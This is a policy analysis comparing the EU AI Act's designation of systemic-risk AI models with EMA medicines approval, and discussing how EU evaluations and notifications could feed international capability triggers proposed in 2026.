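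The burden of proof also differs. Article 12 requires the Commission to refuse a medicine if the company hasn't properly or sufficiently demonstrated its quality, safety or efficacy, so gaps in the evidence count against the company. An AI provider contesting the compute threshold similarly has to prove its case. But if the Commission wants to designate a model below the threshold or take a model off the market, it has to make the case itself, often with evidence that the provider holds.

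### What AI designation could borrow

Some parts of the medicines procedure would be useful even if models never had to wait for approval.

One difference is that the European Medicines Agency uses two separate assessments, whereas under the AI Act, when the scientific panel helps with a case, the Commission appoints one rapporteur and two contributors, who work together. If two teams each wrote a report before seeing the other's, comparing the reports would show where a conclusion depended on who had done the work. The teams might disagree, for example, on whether a model that is excellent at cyberattacks but mediocre at everything else belongs in the systemic-risk class. The check would be weaker if both teams relied on the provider's test results, since a flaw in those tests would mislead both.

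A second team would also double the work, and by the earlier estimate, testing every model once a year would already take up most of the AI safety unit's time. The EMA can have two teams because national agencies supply the assessors and companies pay a fee with each application. Providers pay no fee for a notification under the AI Act. National AI institutes could probably supply a second team for a few disputed cases a year, which might be enough.

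Publishing the assessments would take far fewer resources. The EMA says it publishes a monthly list of the medicines it is evaluating, so the public learns about an application before there is a decision. After an authorisation, it must publish the committee's assessment, without the company's confidential information, and a summary that ordinary readers can understand. If a company withdraws its application, the EMA publishes the reasons. Similar reports on AI models would let outside researchers check the Commission's reasoning and let providers see how it had treated comparable models. Some details would have to stay secret, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous.

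A re-examination by new assessors would also be quicker for providers than a court case. Eisai got a different opinion in 112 days, whereas Opera waited more than two and a half years for a judgment under the Digital Markets Act. But the EMA's ban on new evidence would be a poor fit. It makes sense for a finished trial, but a provider may train its model further in those 112 days, and a re-examination based on the old version could be out of date by the time it is complete.

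### Why a model is harder to approve than a medicine

Both sides in the lecanemab dispute relied on the same trial and agreed that the difference was 0.45 points, but they disagreed about whether it justified the risk. Experts assessing an AI model might not even agree on its score, which can depend on how testers count refusals. This problem has no real counterpart in a trial that fixes its main measure in advance and assigns patients at random. Dangerous-capability tests also require experts to infer what an attacker could do with a model in the world from what it does in a test.

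Trials can also miss rare side effects. About 900 people received lecanemab in the main trial. If none of them had experienced a particular side effect, its true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 300 (by a standard rule, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of patients). This is one reason the EMA can order further safety studies after approval. The problem is far worse for AI, because people may use a model billions of times and a single successful attack could be a catastrophe. Several thousand tests without a failure are therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

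The committee resolved the lecanemab case by narrowing the group of eligible patients, but a general-purpose model has no particular group or use to narrow. The closest equivalent is to restrict access, as OpenAI did when it offered only selected customers a model that can exploit software flaws. This works only while the provider controls the model. One leaked copy of a dangerous model could reach attackers everywhere, whereas a doctor who prescribes lecanemab too widely endangers individual patients.

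Medicines also change after release, and the law has rules for this, so the fact that AI models change is a weaker objection than it looks. Article 16a of the medicines regulation sorts changes by risk. A company can make the most minor changes immediately and tell the EMA afterwards, but it needs a full scientific assessment and approval for the most serious ones. A similar scheme for AI could let a provider fix a translation error at once but require a new assessment before it adds a large amount of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. Sorting the changes correctly would be difficult, since a little fine-tuning can sometimes greatly improve a skill.

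The EMA's time limits fit AI models worst of all. The company in the earlier example finishes training on 19 November 2026 and plans to release its model on 1 March 2027. If it applied for approval on the day training ended and had clock stops of the usual length, it would get the committee's opinion on 18 October 2027 and the Commission's decision on 24 December, almost ten months after the planned release. The EMA's accelerated procedure, which cuts the assessment to 150 days for medicines of major public health interest, would save only two of those months.

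The preparations would also start too early. EMA advises companies to hold a first meeting about seven months before they apply. In this example, that would be April 2026, before the company reserved its chips in September.

The model would probably be out of date by the time of the decision. OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra. A medicine can stay in use for decades, so a year of assessment takes up a much smaller part of its useful life.

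In urgent cases, medicines law allows the Commission to authorise a medicine for a serious disease before the full clinical data are available, if the benefit of having it now outweighs the risk from the missing data (Article 14-a). This conditional authorisation lasts one year at a time, and the company has to complete further studies. A one-year permit with compulsory testing would suit the short life of an AI model better than a standard authorisation. But the Commission can grant a conditional authorisation only if the benefits outweigh the risks on the evidence so far, and the methods for judging this for AI models are still immature.

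### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Proposals to approve AI the way medicines are approved usually take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model, because it both assesses medicines and decides whether to approve them. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the American lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had proved them safe and effective in trials. The idea became much better known in May 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before it was widely deployed. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported an agency that would license the most capable models.

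In *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed approval gates at several points in a model's life. At each gate, the developer would have to prove that it was safe to continue. This would deal better with dangers that arise during training than a single check before sale would. The EU's rules for models already require assessment throughout development, but the provider decides whether the results are good enough to proceed.

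In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that an approval system simply copied from medicines would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, since it could be the model, an adapted version or the system built around it. Many companies share responsibility for the result. The harms may spread from one place to another, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. But Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval permanently, and they think better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems.

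Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, objects to the goal as well as the method. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, because its effects depend on what people do with it. He also argues that strict controls on development would concentrate power in governments and a few large companies, so he would regulate harmful uses instead. The concern about concentrated power is serious, because Google could survive a year-long approval procedure much more easily than a start-up with one model could. But regulating uses does little to stop a criminal who has downloaded a dangerous model and won't obey the rules.

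The case for making a product wait is strongest for open-source models. If the Commission finds an ordinary chatbot too dangerous, the provider can switch it off, and the EU can withdraw an approved medicine from pharmacies. But neither the provider nor the EU can do much about an open-source model once thousands of people have copies. A short wait, only for models that approach an agreed danger level, would also avoid most of the objections about time. Providers that signed the Code of Practice must give the AI Office their model report by the day of release. If the report were due 20 business days earlier, the time the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations, the company in the example would have to submit it by 1 February 2027. The AI Office could then run one independent test before anyone downloaded the model, and the release could still go ahead on 1 March if the results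 were good.

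## Using the EU procedure to feed an international decision

The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the EU market, but it can't decide for other countries. In 2026 several governments proposed an international body to deal with the most capable models. Some want the body to act on a capability trigger, meaning that governments agree in advance on a level of capability and on what they will do once a model reaches it. Such a body would need evidence about particular models, and the AI Act already requires companies and officials to produce some.

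### The proposals of 2026

The proposal closest to a trigger came from Finland and Norway on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, signed the first version, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The first list was geographically broad, including Kenya, Singapore and Kazakhstan, but it had only 8 of the EU's 27 members and lacked the US, China, France and the UK. The call does not specify the thresholds or who would decide that a model had crossed one.

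Canada wants a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before their release, and raised the idea with G20 and then G7 ministers (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he said something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The civil society groups behind the November open letter want the EU to back the board.

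Prime Minister Mark Carney's model for it is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and has a small secretariat in Basel (Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026)). The FSB can't bind its members, but every November it publishes a list of banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. National supervisors collect the data, a committee in Basel uses the data to calculate scores, and national authorities then make the listed banks hold more capital. So an international designation based on national evidence can work without a treaty. However, the figures are almost a year old when the list comes out, which is acceptable for banks but would make them useless for designating AI models.

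A third text, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), came out of a meeting in Paris on 9 November. It lists as signatories six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. The declaration doesn't create a body or a trigger, but a trigger would be hard to operate without something like this framework.

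Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Financial Times that the Commission is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk's summary of the article. The OECD says the AI Office already represents the Commission in the G7, the G20 and the international network of AI safety institutes. Smaller agreements are appearing too. On 12 November the UK, which wasn't among the first signatories of the Norwegian call, signed a statement with Norway that covers AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

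The US is the main obstacle. According to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (2026), it was rejecting any push to regulate AI in September, when the other countries issued their call at the UN. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, helped by voters' worries about AI and data centres. According to Uuk, von der Leyen sees the new Congress as an opening for talks on global rules, but not a quick one.

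The opening is limited because Donald Trump still conducts US foreign policy, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so the Democrats couldn't ratify one alone. Congress could more plausibly try to require American developers to test their models and report the results within the US, although Trump could veto the bill. Such a law would give the US findings to contribute if a later president joined an international body.

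### Early warning

The Act is most useful here because it gives early warning. A company that plans to release a large model in the EU must notify the Commission before training it. In the earlier example, the company notifies on 21 September 2026 and releases its model on 1 March 2027, so the Commission knows about the model 23 weeks earlier than an international body that learned of it only on release day.

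The notification contains a compute figure but doesn't describe what the model will be able to do. Providers' forecasts of when their models will reach the next risk tier would be more informative, though only companies that follow the Code of Practice have promised to make them.

Models that a company keeps for itself are a bigger problem. If the trigger were the ability to do AI research without people, the first model to reach it would quite likely be in use inside its developer's laboratory, and the developer would probably have no duty to tell the Commission about it. The same goes for a model sold only outside the EU.

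### Comparable findings

Suppose governments agree to meet as soon as a model lets one person carry out a cyberattack that used to take ten experienced professionals. That threshold is fixed, but the Act's central term, "high-impact capabilities", shifts as models improve because it compares each model with the best of its time. If the agreement used that term instead, nearly every leading release would require governments to meet.

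The Commission's classification of a model therefore can't serve as the international finding. The evaluation results behind it might, but only if other countries can interpret them. Suppose the AI Office tests a model with a web browser and a code interpreter, and the model completes 68% of a set of attacks. An institute in Singapore tests the same model without tools, and it completes 52%. If the agreed threshold is 60%, the two reach opposite conclusions even though both tested the model properly. The standardised format promised in Paris would help people notice the difference in test conditions, but governments would also have to agree on those conditions to remove it.

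Compute figures are easier to use across countries, since an arithmetic operation is the same everywhere. But countries would still have to agree on which operations to count. For example, the EU includes the compute a provider uses to generate private training data, and another country might leave it out. Thresholds also differ. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold but well below California's 10^26.

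### An independent check

On paper, the Commission can check a provider's results thoroughly, because it can demand the model's weights and the same access that the provider's own staff have. Few if any other regulators have such powers over frontier models, and these powers would be the hardest part of the procedure for an international body to obtain.

The capacity to use them is more limited. The AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for outside help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). That averages about €1.5 million per lot, which is small compared with the cost of developing the models. On 16 November 2026 the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers urged Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it (Ethics Advice Mechanism's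 *The next phase of artificial intelligence*).

A check by the European Commission is independent of the provider but not of the EU, and other governments may want their own experts to take part. The Commission's rules on appointing outside experts don't mention nationality, so it could probably include evaluators from a Canadian or Kenyan institute. They would have to keep what they learned confidential, even from their own governments. But if they could publicly confirm that the tests were sound, the result would be easier to accept abroad.

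### From an alert to a designation

The efficient model from the earlier example was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and is almost as good as the best models at cyberattacks. Nobody had to notify the Commission of it, so the procedure starts with the scientific panel. The table shows how long the procedure might take if everyone treats the case as an emergency, and how long it would more likely take.

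| Step | Time limit in law | Fastest | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel writes an alert and votes on it | None | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| The AI Office decides whether to act | 2 weeks from a complete alert | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| The provider answers a request for information | Set by the Commission in each case | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| The Commission gets access to the model and tests it | Set by the Commission for access; none for the tests | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
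| The provider comments on a draft designation | No fixed period | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| The Commission adopts the designation and informs the provider | None | 1 week | 8 weeks |
| Total | | 10 weeks | 30 weeks |

If the panel started work on 1 February 2027, the designation would come on 12 April at the earliest and more likely at the end of August. The law fixes only one of these periods in advance, the AI Office's two weeks, which can run longer if the Office asks for more information. The "likely" column allows one extra week for this.

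The other figures are estimates, some of them based on related rules. The four weeks for tests come from the Code's 20 business days. The two comment periods come from the EU's market surveillance law (ten working days) and the rules on fines under the Act (21 days). The eight weeks for the final decision are a guess, but not a pessimistic one, since the Commission spent ten months on ChatGPT.

The provider can slow the procedure by asking for more time before a deadline expires. The European Commission then weighs how well the provider has justified the request against the harm a delay would do to the investigation. The provider could also slow the procedure by disputing the evaluation, since it is unclear whether the Commission can investigate the systemic risks of a model that isn't yet classified as having systemic risk.

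The Commission could go faster by skipping the first four steps, because it can designate a model on its own initiative. If public tests were convincing enough, it might need only four weeks: one to draft the decision, two for the provider's comments and one to adopt it. But a decision based only on these tests would be easier to challenge in court and less persuasive to other governments.

This timeline applies only to a model below the compute threshold. An international trigger would more often concern a leading model, which is almost certainly above the threshold and so already has systemic-risk status. The Commission would have nothing left to designate, so the procedure would end with the tests, after 7 weeks at the fastest and more likely 19. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the results or declare that the model has a particular capability. The closest thing to an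 official finding would be an order to add safeguards, which the Commission can issue if an evaluation raises serious concern.

These totals need not matter much for a body that only convenes governments. It could call a meeting based on the alert alone, provided that someone is allowed to pass it on.

### What the Commission may send abroad

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone involved in applying it to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects business secrets, source code, investigations, public and national security, and classified information. Members of the scientific panel have a similar duty under their own regulation.

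Under Article 78(5), the Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU when this is necessary and complies with international and trade agreements. They must have a confidentiality arrangement with the country that guarantees adequate protection. Article 78(4) also preserves their existing rights and obligations to exchange information and spread warnings, including across borders.

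Article 78(5) covers regulatory authorities of third countries but doesn't mention international organisations, so a technology stability board probably wouldn't qualify. The government bodies with the most experience of testing frontier models may not qualify either. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, was set up to test models rather than to regulate companies. The Commission might therefore be unsure whether it may send an evaluation to an institute that can interpret it, even though it could send the same file to a foreign regulator without that expertise.

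| Material | Main obstacle | What could probably go to an international body |
|---|---|---|
| Notification and compute figure | Training plans are business secrets | A count of notifications, or rounded figures without names |
| Qualified alert | It may draw on the provider's documents | A version that uses only public tests |
| Model report and answers to requests | Business secrets | Very little without the provider's consent |
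| Evaluation results | Business secrets, and details that would help an attacker | The conclusion and the test conditions |
| Designation | Confidential parts of the reasoning | The fact of the designation, since the Act requires a public list |

The simplest way to share information protected by Article 78's confidentiality rules is to ask the provider for a waiver. Companies in international merger cases often sign waivers that let competition authorities exchange confidential information. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse after signing a declaration in Paris that promises comparable results, though a provider with something to hide could still do so.

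In proceedings over a possible fine, the European Commission can disclose information that a provider calls confidential if there is an overriding interest in doing so. The provider has a week to object. If it objects and the Commission decides to disclose the information anyway, the Commission must wait at least a week after that decision before doing so. But this rule covers only documents in such proceedings, so it wouldn't help if a model were dangerous but its provider had broken no rule, because the Commission would have opened no proceedings.

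A treaty would solve the problem more completely, because the EU's international agreements take precedence over ordinary EU legislation such as the AI Act. Of the two main proposals, an informal board like Canada's could start work within months, but it would give the Commission no new legal basis for handing over secrets. The UN institution in the Finnish and Norwegian call might provide one, but it would take years to negotiate.

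A foreign government could arguably also send the Commission sensitive evidence without the provider seeing it, because a provider's right of access to the Commission's file doesn't extend to the internal documents of "other competent authorities". The provider must still be shown any evidence that the Commission needs to prove an infringement.

### Disputes and consequences

A provider that disagrees with the Commission can go to the General Court. That works tolerably well for companies, but it was never meant for disputes between governments. In a case brought by Venezuela, the Court of Justice held in 2021 that a country outside the EU can in principle challenge an EU decision if it shows that the decision concerns it directly. The judges would then examine whether the Commission had reasoned properly, not whether the model could attack a hospital. The US government would also be unlikely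 to accept an EU court's ruling on an American model as final. An international body would need its own technical referees, who could repeat a disputed test within days.

The effect of an EU designation is also too specific to reuse internationally. Designation gives the provider extra duties but doesn't pause a release. It also places no obligations on other governments, whereas an international trigger has to be about what governments do.

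The World Health Organization's experience shows how much it matters whether an international decision commits governments to specific measures. Countries report outbreaks to the WHO, a committee of experts advises, and the director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency. He declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, which was reasonably early, but the declaration didn't commit anyone to do anything in particular, and many governments took few serious measures until March.

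### Combining findings from several countries

Governments could ask several authorities to test a model and then apply a decision rule to their results. Suppose the EU, Canada and Singapore test it separately. Each has a 10% chance of reporting that a harmless model has crossed the line and a 20% chance of missing one that has.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real crossing |
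|---|---|---|
| One authority alone decides | 10% | 20% |
| One positive finding out of three is enough | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Two positive findings out of three are needed | 2.8% | 10.4% |

The number of positive findings required should depend on what the trigger does. If it only brings officials to a meeting, a false alarm leads to little more than unnecessary travel, so one finding should be enough. If it takes a product off the market worldwide, requiring two is safer. These figures assume that the three make mistakes independently. If all of them rely on the provider's own tests, they will tend to be wrong together, and three findings will be little stronger as evidence than one.

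*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a more complete design, in which an international organisation certifies countries and leaves them to supervise companies. Members would refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries. Aviation safety works in a similar way. Co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now chairs the EU's scientific panel.

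This design would suit the EU because the organisation would judge the Commission's procedure as a whole and wouldn't need to see every provider's secrets. The EU might meet the standard for legal powers but not for staffing. Certification is better for checking national supervision than for giving urgent warnings, because it is slow and doesn't show when a particular model has crossed a threshold.

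Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten (2025) propose something closer to a trigger in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Their treaty would set a compute threshold above which developers need strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models, their security and the companies' governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The EU's notifications would be well suited to identifying the developers who meet the threshold. Pausing development would require a power that the Commission doesn't clearly have, since the Act doesn't expressly let it stop a training run. Compute is also an imperfect measure, so the network would need some way to bring in models below the threshold, as the Commission can by designation.

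### Is the EU procedure a good foundation?

The best argument for building on the Act is that it already exists. In his August letter, FSB chair Andrew Bailey complained that many countries have no working system for controlling how companies build and release the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. The Act has named roles, a duty to notify in advance, experts who can raise an alarm, and an authority that can compel answers. It also gives the accused company a hearing and the right to go to court. Governments starting from nothing would probably spend years arguing over these points.

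The procedure was nevertheless built to regulate a market, so it can miss a model that nobody plans to sell, and its legal test has no fixed level. The evidence would still be useful to an international body, but these flaws mean that the body couldn't simply adopt the Commission's conclusions.

Getting foreign governments to trust the Commission's decisions is the harder problem. The Commission investigates a model, decides its status and defends the decision in court. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has allowed a similar concentration of powers because judges can review the results. Companies inside the EU have come to accept this, but a foreign government has less reason to. The Commission also has trade interests and a president who campaigns for global AI rules. Its regulation on the scientific panel lets it withhold the panel's opinions where publishing them would disclose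 the EU's "strategic interests". An American official could fairly ask whether such interests had influenced a finding against an American model.

For these reasons, the EU would be more convincing as one source of evidence among several than as the body that decides. It could give an international body early notice of large models and a well-documented test result, and let others repeat the test before anyone acts on the result.

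Much of this wouldn't require a change to the Act. The Commission could negotiate confidentiality arrangements with countries that have a suitable regulator, ask providers for waivers before a crisis, and invite foreign experts into its evaluations. It could also state in each evaluation whether the model meets an internationally agreed description, such as being able to do the work of ten professional attackers. That statement would have no legal effect in the EU, but other governments could act on it without first interpreting "high-impact capabilities".
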